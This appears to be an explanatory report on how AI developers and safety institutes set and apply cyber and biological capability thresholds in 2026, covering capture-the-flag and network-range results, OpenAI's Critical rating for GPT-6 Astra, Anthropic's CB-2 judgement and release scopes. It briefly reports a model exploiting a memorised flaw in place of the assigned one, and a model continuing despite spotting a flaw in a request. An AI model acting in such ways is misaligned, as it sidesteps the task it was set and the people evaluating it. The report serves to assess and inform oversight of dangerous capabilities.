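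Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework. The cyber definition seems to have remained in place through the autumn, because a Russian news report in November, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, described the Critical rating of GPT-6 Cyber in much the same terms.

### Single challenges and real software

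The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a piece of text in a computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. A program can check the answer, so testers can run many challenges with little effort. Before April 2025 no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level challenges, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack may require dozens of steps on several computers.

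Other tests use flaws from real software. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and awards partial credit for progress towards a working exploit. OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and awards full credit if any attempt takes complete control. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would therefore have a 67% chance of full credit. This is a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it overstates how often a single attempt succeeds.

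CAISI and UK AISI used the same benchmark to assess a Chinese model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST published the assessment on 23 July, after officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, so the halt had at least one exception.

In a vulnerability discovery test, the model has to find the flaw itself. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 confirmed flaws from the code engines of two browsers. The model submits a demonstration of the flaw, and the grader runs it against both the flawed software and a repaired version. A demonstration that still works after the repair must depend on another flaw. OpenAI found that the public grader could not always correctly identify which flaw made a demonstration work, and added an AI agent to check.

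Testers have no list of answers when they test whether a model can find previously unknown flaws. Experts have to confirm each discovery by hand, which is slow, but the answers can't have been in the model's training data.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model attempts a complete attack. UK AISI's range The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

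Mythos Preview's results varied widely between attempts. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the improvement over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three complete runs.

Harder ranges followed, including Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, has stronger defences than The Last Ones.

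| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
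| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range is now of little use for showing what models at this level cannot do. Success rates on it also don't distinguish the two Astra models, though the models still differ in cost and time.

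According to Help Net Security, the models also worked in ways that UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Given a goal but no instructions on how to reach it, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

Nobody was defending the network in the ranges that UK AISI used in the spring. According to UK AISI, those ranges lacked defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Active defense could make a large difference. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, the attacker would have only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed.

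Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team. It was also small, with no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment found in most companies. UK AISI had to turn off one Windows protection for technical reasons. The router mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login details. The next version will test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

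Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's security, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test had no defenders, so it also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But the centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders in the test is also little reassurance for a company that has no one monitoring its network at night.

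### How fast the results go out of date

UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. This is called a time horizon. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a year it grows by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a one-hour time horizon would grow to nearly three hours in a year. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that in February 2026 AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 4.7 months, which would turn one hour into almost six over a year. AISI also cites research on software tasks that implies a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

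The 4.7-month estimate predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In December, UK AISI called the progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow. However, the institute had warned in the spring that the trend doesn't show when a model will reach a particular threshold, or how it would perform against a defended company. A model's time horizon could double without the model getting any better at evading a security team, if the tasks used to measure it never require it to avoid detection.

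### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of Astra showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, though it had not yet found that Astra met the definition. It announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). As a precaution, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring the model for dangerous actions whenever Astra worked as an agent, including during training and testing.

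On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" be Critical. A significant number of projects remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. The company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, but that pause followed the Hugging Face attack, so it can't be attributed solely to the precautionary rating.

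OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had been applying stricter controls for more than three weeks, and it had restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. The designation therefore changed less in practice than the 7 August announcement had.

OpenAI paused work, wrote new security rules and resumed under them, so it could argue that it followed the framework's instruction to halt development. This is difficult to check because the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare those rules with. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it was still using the 2025 definition when it designated Astra.

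The strongest evidence for the designation came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and ordinary research tools. They could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a widely used browser through previously unknown flaws. The experts then discovered that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

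In Irregular's outside tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges predicted to be hardest.

The automated tests were less convincing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because Astra's training data included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a set of 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and found two previously unknown flaws.

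OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. In September the company could cite one browser and one operating system from its own laboratory, along with Irregular's mixed results. It had a good reason not to name the products, since their users might not yet have installed a fix, but outsiders therefore can't judge how many systems Astra can defeat or how well protected they were. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives pass marks for several biology tests but none for the cyber tests, so readers also can't tell what result would have kept Astra at High.

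Three months later, Zero Energy provided better evidence that Astra met the other Critical condition. UK AISI gave Astra only a goal, and the model devised new techniques and reached the goal in every completed run. The network was hardened, but it had no defenders, and the router mistake helped the model. The designation looks right given this result, but OpenAI's public case for it in September included less evidence than its own definition required.

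Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so all models that pass it get the same rating. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. On ExploitGym, a larger test of whether models can exploit known flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, The Insider reports. Customers and governments will have to use test results to judge how much more dangerous the next model is.

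### When an expert has to help

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. The model's contribution is hard to separate from that of the researchers who used it, which is why OpenAI barred its experts from helping Astra in the browser test.

Even in that test, the experts gave Astra a little help. They noticed that it had attacked a version of the browser with weaker protections, and told it to try the official one. Astra's second success still seems to count as "without human intervention", though on a strict reading it might not. The experts did not tell Astra how to get past the protections that the first version lacked, and any attacker would notice that an exploit had failed.

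The harder case is a model that can't finish an exploit without an expert's ideas. Suppose 20 skilled attackers can each produce one exploit a month, and working with the model raises this to five each. Their total goes from 20 a month to 100, but it still depends on the number of skilled attackers. If the model could work alone, the total would depend only on how much computing power someone could buy, and people with no skill could produce exploits too.

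A separate, higher threshold for models that work alone therefore makes sense. But a rise from 20 exploits to 100 is also serious, particularly if the 20 attackers work for a hostile intelligence service. OpenAI's High threshold might cover such a model, because a shortage of expert time is one of the bottlenecks to larger attacks. To find out, testers would have to compare experts working with and without the model. UK AISI did not do this with Zero Energy, so its results show what the Astra models can do alone, but not how much they would help a person.

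### When success is expensive

OpenAI's cyber thresholds set no limit on cost, and its framework calls for testing a model at its most capable settings. A test with a low budget could miss a dangerous ability. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, for each attempt at its harder single challenges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Under a 50-million limit, at least half of its successful runs would have failed.

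Attackers care about the average cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. If an attempt costs $50,000 and works one time in 20, each success costs $1 million on average. Few criminals would pay that, but a government might for a valuable enough target.

It is better to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold, even though few people can afford to use it that way, because the price may fall. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a fall of 61% between models released 75 days apart. If the cost of a $1 million attack fell at the same rate, it would be about $60,000 after three more models. A single price drop doesn't establish a trend, but safeguards can take months to build, so waiting until an attack is cheap would leave little time. The cost should also be published, so that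 defenders know what sort of attacker to expect.

### When the tools do much of the work

A model rarely attacks anything without a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and may run many copies of it at once. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra could use up to 64 copies. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so the rating applies to the model and scaffold together.

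A weaker model with a better scaffold might therefore cross a threshold it previously missed. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if the company adds a significant feature or builds a much more capable agent. But an attacker could write a better scaffold a year after release, without telling OpenAI. To account for this, OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound and promises to reassess as scaffolds improve. A test can rule out a capability only for scaffolds no better than the one the testers used, so a developer needs either a wide safety margin or regular retesting.

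The opposite mistake is to attribute to a model what its tools can do without it. Suppose ordinary hacking software breaks into 30 of 100 test systems on its own, 35 when a weak model controls it, and 80 when a strong model does. The weak model adds only five, so restricting it would achieve little. But suppose a different set of tools breaks into none of the systems on its own and 60 when the same weak model controls it. The model is the same, but none of those 60 break-ins would happen without it, so its developer should treat it as dangerous.

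## Capability thresholds for biological risk

UK AISI could let GPT-6 Astra attack a simulated company network and see whether it broke in. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, because a successful test would produce the weapon. Even partial checks are difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the company could not establish by experiment whether the biological designs the model produced before launch would work.

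A biological attack could also do much more harm than a cyberattack and be harder to stop. A hacked hospital can disconnect its computers and restore its files, but a contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers within days, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and make, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time.

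Biology is safer than cybersecurity in one respect, because a model can write and run an exploit itself, while a person has to physically make a biological weapon. Making one takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice, such as how to notice that a dish of living cells looks unhealthy. A model could therefore answer every question in a virology exam and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

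For these reasons, developers set separate thresholds for biology, which they usually group with chemistry. These thresholds matter more because the NSA's classified threshold covers only cyber ability.

### The levels and the people they assume

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new ones. With such a model, a well-resourced team could go from design to use without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

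OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry as for cybersecurity. A High model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one level, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

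| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using known weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Developing and using new weapons |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known threats |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Creating a new threat, or completing the whole process without people |
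| Google DeepMind's level | People with low to medium resources | Additional harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's 2021 baseline lets testers measure cumulative uplift. If they instead compared each model with the previous year's public models, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model showing much uplift.

Helping novices poses a different risk from helping well-resourced teams. Suppose that 1,000 novices try to make a weapon and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successes rises by 0.09. If ten expert teams try and the model raises each team's chance from 20% to 30%, the expected number rises by one, even though each team's chance grew only 1.5 times and each novice's grew tenfold. With a million novices, however, the expected number of novice successes would rise by 90. A developer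 therefore needs a rough estimate of how many novices and expert teams would try, which it can't get from testing the model.

### Knowledge and design tests

Scores on exam questions are the easiest evidence to collect. On one set that Anthropic uses, which covers virology problems involving images, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. A low score could rule out that a model gives beginners reliable advice, but a high score doesn't show that a beginner could use the advice.

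In longer tests, a model plans a complex piece of work from start to finish, and each part is scored against a rubric. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one such task and 0.77 on another, where the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earned points, and did not think the model had become less capable. That explanation is reasonable, but if a change of style can move a model across the 0.80 threshold, an expert has to interpret the score.

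Tests related to CB-2 require original work. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data on RNA sequences, which a model could not have memorised. The model had to predict how well unfamiliar sequences would perform and then design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5's average prediction score was higher than 90% of theirs, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of them did. Anthropic calls the task "necessary but insufficient" evidence of an ability to design new biological sequences, because it covers only an early part of the work.

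### Expert judgement and planning trials

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge its answers. They can notice mistakes that would ruin a real project but that an exam score would not reveal. The specialists who tested Mythos 5 praised its command of the scientific literature, and two biologists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. Testers also found that it chose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and gave optimistic plans that it had to retract when challenged. Sometimes it detected a flaw in a request and continued anyway.

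These judgements depend on who tests the model. Anthropic found that the most expert chemists got the most out of the model. A panel of excellent scientists may therefore overestimate how much the model would help a novice, and a panel with little experience of AI models may underestimate what a skilled user could achieve.

In a planning trial, people write a plan for a task, with or without a model, and experts grade the plans. In 2024, the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between planning with AI and planning with only the internet, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. The models of that time were much weaker than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's 2026 biology trial, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI models, reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. Every plan still had at least one critical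 gap.

The card mentions no internet-only group for the biology trial, so its uplift figures are based on the participants' own estimates of how they would have done without the model. Anthropic's chemistry trial had such a group, but with only three people, compared with seven who used the model. Even a large planning trial with a good comparison group could show only that a model improves plans, because participants don't have to carry them out.

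### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial can show whether people succeed in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public one, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use models.

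The participants worked without human help for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represent building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

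Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. The trial was less able to detect an effect than its designers had planned, because they had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

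The people with models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

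If 20 in 100 novices could do a task with only the internet, the estimate implies that about 28 could do it with a model. Given the interval, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52, so the models may have hindered novices or more than doubled the number who succeeded. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models helped at least a little. An average effect much above 2.6 times looks unlikely for these models and users. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for every step of a longer project isn't justified, because the same analysis estimated an effect of only 1.32 times on completing the core sequence.

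Models that outscored experts in exams helped novices so little partly because the novices could not recognise a wrong answer. In the task that required assembling DNA, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with models ordered supplies sooner than people without them but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what good technique looks like. The people with models also came to think less of them over the weeks.

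The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But a determined attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and might be better at using models than the participants were. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a picture to one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include all three companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board and joined discussions of the design, but had no authority over the design.

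Newer models are more capable than the ones in the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 in the second half of the study and to Claude Opus 4.1 only days before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the best laboratory evidence comes from tests of models that few people would now choose.

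### The precautionary ratings of 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards and security measures that it had reserved for models able to help people with basic technical skills make biological weapons. The model's *System card* reported planning trials, red-teaming and several knowledge tests, and Anthropic concluded from them that it could not rule out that the model could give this kind of help. Anthropic later called applying ASL-3 "a precautionary decision".

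OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent. It treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The laboratory trial offers a partial check on these decisions, because Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use. They showed no large average benefit, but the interval includes a doubling of success, so the result doesn't prove the rating wrong. Anthropic also had to decide in May 2025, nine months before the results came out. Its threshold requires "significant" help without saying how much that is, so people who agreed that AI multiplied success by 1.4 could still disagree about whether Opus 4 had crossed it.

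Anthropic says it would now, as a precaution, give a CB-1 rating to any model as strong as Mythos 5 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It gives the same rating to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model from October 2026, so CB-1 no longer distinguishes Anthropic's most dangerous current models from its least dangerous ones.

A correct rating also does not protect anyone unless the safeguards are running. For eleven months, chats with Anthropic's contractors ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

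### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. These two statements seem hard to reconcile. Anthropic said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than those it had made for earlier models.

The two statements are consistent because CB-2 is about replacing experts, not helping them. A team that already has a world-leading specialist may work faster and be more likely to succeed with Mythos 5. A team without one would still need to recruit one, because the model rarely produced new ideas and often failed to flag a bad plan. Anthropic considered these two weaknesses the most disqualifying. It gave less weight to invented citations and forgotten instructions, which it expects better tools and prompts to reduce.

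The strongest evidence against Anthropic's conclusion came from its own tests. Three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert user of AI models. Each pair had Mythos 5 and 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent graders ranked the plans from two of the three generalist pairs above those from all three specialist pairs for both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

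If Mythos 5 lets a generalist outperform a specialist, it seems to be replacing expertise, as CB-2 requires. But six pairs is a very small sample. If the pairs were ranked at random on a single measure, there would be a one-in-five chance of at least two generalist pairs ranking above all the specialists. Because everyone had the model, the exercise also could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. No one tested the plans on a plant. The result is a good reason to run a larger exercise, but Anthropic was entitled not to treat it as decisive. The company itself says that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas".

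A change in the definition of CB-2 is more troubling. The threshold used to focus on whether a model could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms. The new wording is about replacing world-leading specialists. It appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out twelve days before Mythos 5. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

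Anthropic says Mythos 5 can probably help expert teams develop new weapons faster and "materially increase their chances of success". Arguing that such a model fell short of the threshold would have been much harder under the old wording. Anthropic may have always meant replacement and worded it badly. Even so, a company that rewords a threshold just before a model comes close to it should publish its assessment under both versions.

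CB-2 may also measure the wrong thing. The states most likely to run a secret weapons programme can often employ good scientists, who would supply the judgement and ideas that Mythos 5 lacks. The earlier example of ten expert teams shows that a moderate improvement for such programmes could add more risk than a large one for beginners. These states are also the hardest to stop from gaining access. Anthropic accepts that a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a "significant chance" of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights, but it does not think such states are prioritising this.

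Anthropic took stricter precautions than the rating alone would suggest. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research as well as obvious weapons work, and planned to let vetted scientists use the full abilities of Mythos 5. It rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models. Its reasoning about CB-2 is therefore consistent with the new definition, but a reader who looked only at the rating would miss the more important finding, that the model could help a capable team.

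### Opus 5.5 and an unnamed middle level

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to the general public in September 2026. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, the company treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2 (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, the restricted model released earlier that month. Red-teamers found that it still struggled to produce new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and users without the relevant expertise did not notice its scientific errors.

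This last weakness is more reassuring about novices, who had the same difficulty in the laboratory trial, than about experts, who would catch many of the errors.

The Opus 5.5 rating is also somewhat uncertain because Anthropic compared the model with Mythos 5.1. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic said it held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". If that judgement was wrong, the Opus 5.5 rating is probably wrong too.

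Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same broad biology classifiers as Fable 5. Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower protections against known weapons. All of these models have the same official rating, above CB-1 and below CB-2, so in practice Anthropic recognises a middle level that neither definition describes. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that Opus 5 falls short at cyberattacks and biological threats, even though Anthropic presents it as equal to Fable 5 or better on many practical tasks. If thezvi is right, lighter classifiers make sense for Opus 5. If Anthropic published a definition of the middle level, outsiders could check whether the company applies it consistently.

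### Judgement, weak proxies and the cost of waiting

Critics object that these classifications depend on the opinions of a few people and on tests that only loosely resemble the danger. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment from 2026, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic underestimated the model in the RNA task. They calculate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources the model received.

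Anthropic's own results give some support to this suspicion. Most of Mythos 5's scores improved when Anthropic gave it twice as many tokens, much more time and reports of earlier attempts at the same task. Anthropic changed all of these at once, so the result does not show how much the larger budget contributed.

The proxies also produce odd rankings. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA task, although Anthropic estimates that Haiku 5.5's overall ability to help develop new biological weapons is far lower. Anthropic based that estimate on the other results, including Haiku 5.5's trouble with long research tasks. The estimate is probably right, but no single score would have led to it. In an earlier commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the safety level Anthropic had chosen for that model but thought that its process for choosing one "is breaking down".

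Defenders of precaution reply that waiting for proof would be worse. Conclusive proof that a model can help someone make a biological weapon would come only after someone had made one with its help. Good indirect evidence takes so long to gather that it describes older models, as the laboratory trial shows. An unnecessary classifier frustrates some biologists and delays some useful work, but Anthropic can remove it later. The release of a contagious pathogen, they argue, would do far more harm and could not be undone.

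There is also evidence that people have tried to use AI models to develop biological weapons. In autumn 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes cases in which scientific researchers used the models to develop such weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is more cautious, referring only to "possible efforts". Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, told the Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. If he is right, developers already have to worry about well-resourced teams among their users, though the cases do not show how much the models helped these teams.

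The argument for precaution is strong enough to justify safeguards on a model that might be dangerous, but it does not excuse weak tests. If a developer cannot say what result would lower a rating, the rating will never come down, and biologists will have to accept restrictions on every future model whether or not those restrictions prevent anything. Both sides would benefit from larger trials with current models and from a published figure for how much uplift counts as significant, which developers could choose before seeing the results.

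### Who has checked the findings

Outsiders contributed to the tests of Mythos 5. The consultancy Deloitte ran a panel of biological defence specialists, Dyno graded the RNA designs, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had helped develop several of the knowledge tests. But Anthropic chose the tests and combined the results, and one of its officers made the final decision on whether the model had crossed a threshold.

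The reviewers say Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine other dangers. The reviewers want a third party to see all the unpublished data, ask questions and publish its own conclusion. They cite as a model a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

Such a review can lead to disagreement. Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of dangerously speeding up research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on unpublished material to examine this argument. It wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The review did not cover the report's biology section.

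Governments have published little that would settle the matter. UK AISI's detailed work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 covered how well they held, not how much the model could help someone if they were removed. CAISI, which can draw on classified knowledge of weapons, has published almost nothing since June 2026. The public is therefore least likely to see the conclusions of the people best placed to check a company's biological rating.

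## How a threshold result becomes a decision on release scope

A crossed threshold determines which safeguards a developer needs before releasing a model, but does not by itself forbid release. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later because the company believed the safeguards were good enough.

The developer therefore has to consider both what the model can do with its safeguards off and how well the safeguards hold. If the safeguards hold well enough, the developer can sell the model to everyone; otherwise, it can withhold the model or offer it only to users it trusts. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because it lacked strong enough safeguards, and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone in June. In the month before the June launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and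 engineers working on safeguards.

A developer can also restrict a model more than its formal rating requires. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* puts the cyber ability of Mythos 5.1 in the lower risk category of the company's compliance framework. Anthropic still limited the version with relaxed cyber safeguards to vetted users.

### The range of release scopes

| Release scope | Who can use the model | Example from 2026 |
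|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The developer's own staff | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Government only | Official testers | Unreleased models that CAISI had evaluated by May |
| Trusted partners | Organisations the developer has chosen | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Vetted individuals | People who have passed identity and other checks | Claude Opus 5.5 with relaxed cyber safeguards |
| Everyone, with safeguards | Any customer | Claude Fable 5 |
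| Open weights | Anyone with powerful enough computers | Kimi K3 |

Withholding a model may be temporary. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision in August to delay GPT-6 Astra, which customers received a month later. Government-only access is also usually a step toward wider release, and private evaluators may have the model at the same time.

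An open-weight release is the only kind that a developer can't reverse. Once people have downloaded a model such as Kimi K3, its developer can't screen their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model, and users can train it to stop refusing requests.

Anthropic also uses a release scope between trusted partners and the public. In August it put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that customers receive a description of each flaw or a suggested patch, and that the product blocks requests to carry out an attack. By November, enterprise customers could use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining Anthropic's verification programme,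 according to Help Net Security. Limiting the output prevents most misuse, although a list of flaws in someone else's code would still help an attacker.

### How one model can have several scopes

A split release depends on the classifiers between the user and the model. When they flag something, a Fable 5 user gets an answer from a weaker model and a notice saying so. Anthropic loosens some of the classifiers for vetted users, so they get fuller answers from the same model that Fable 5 uses.

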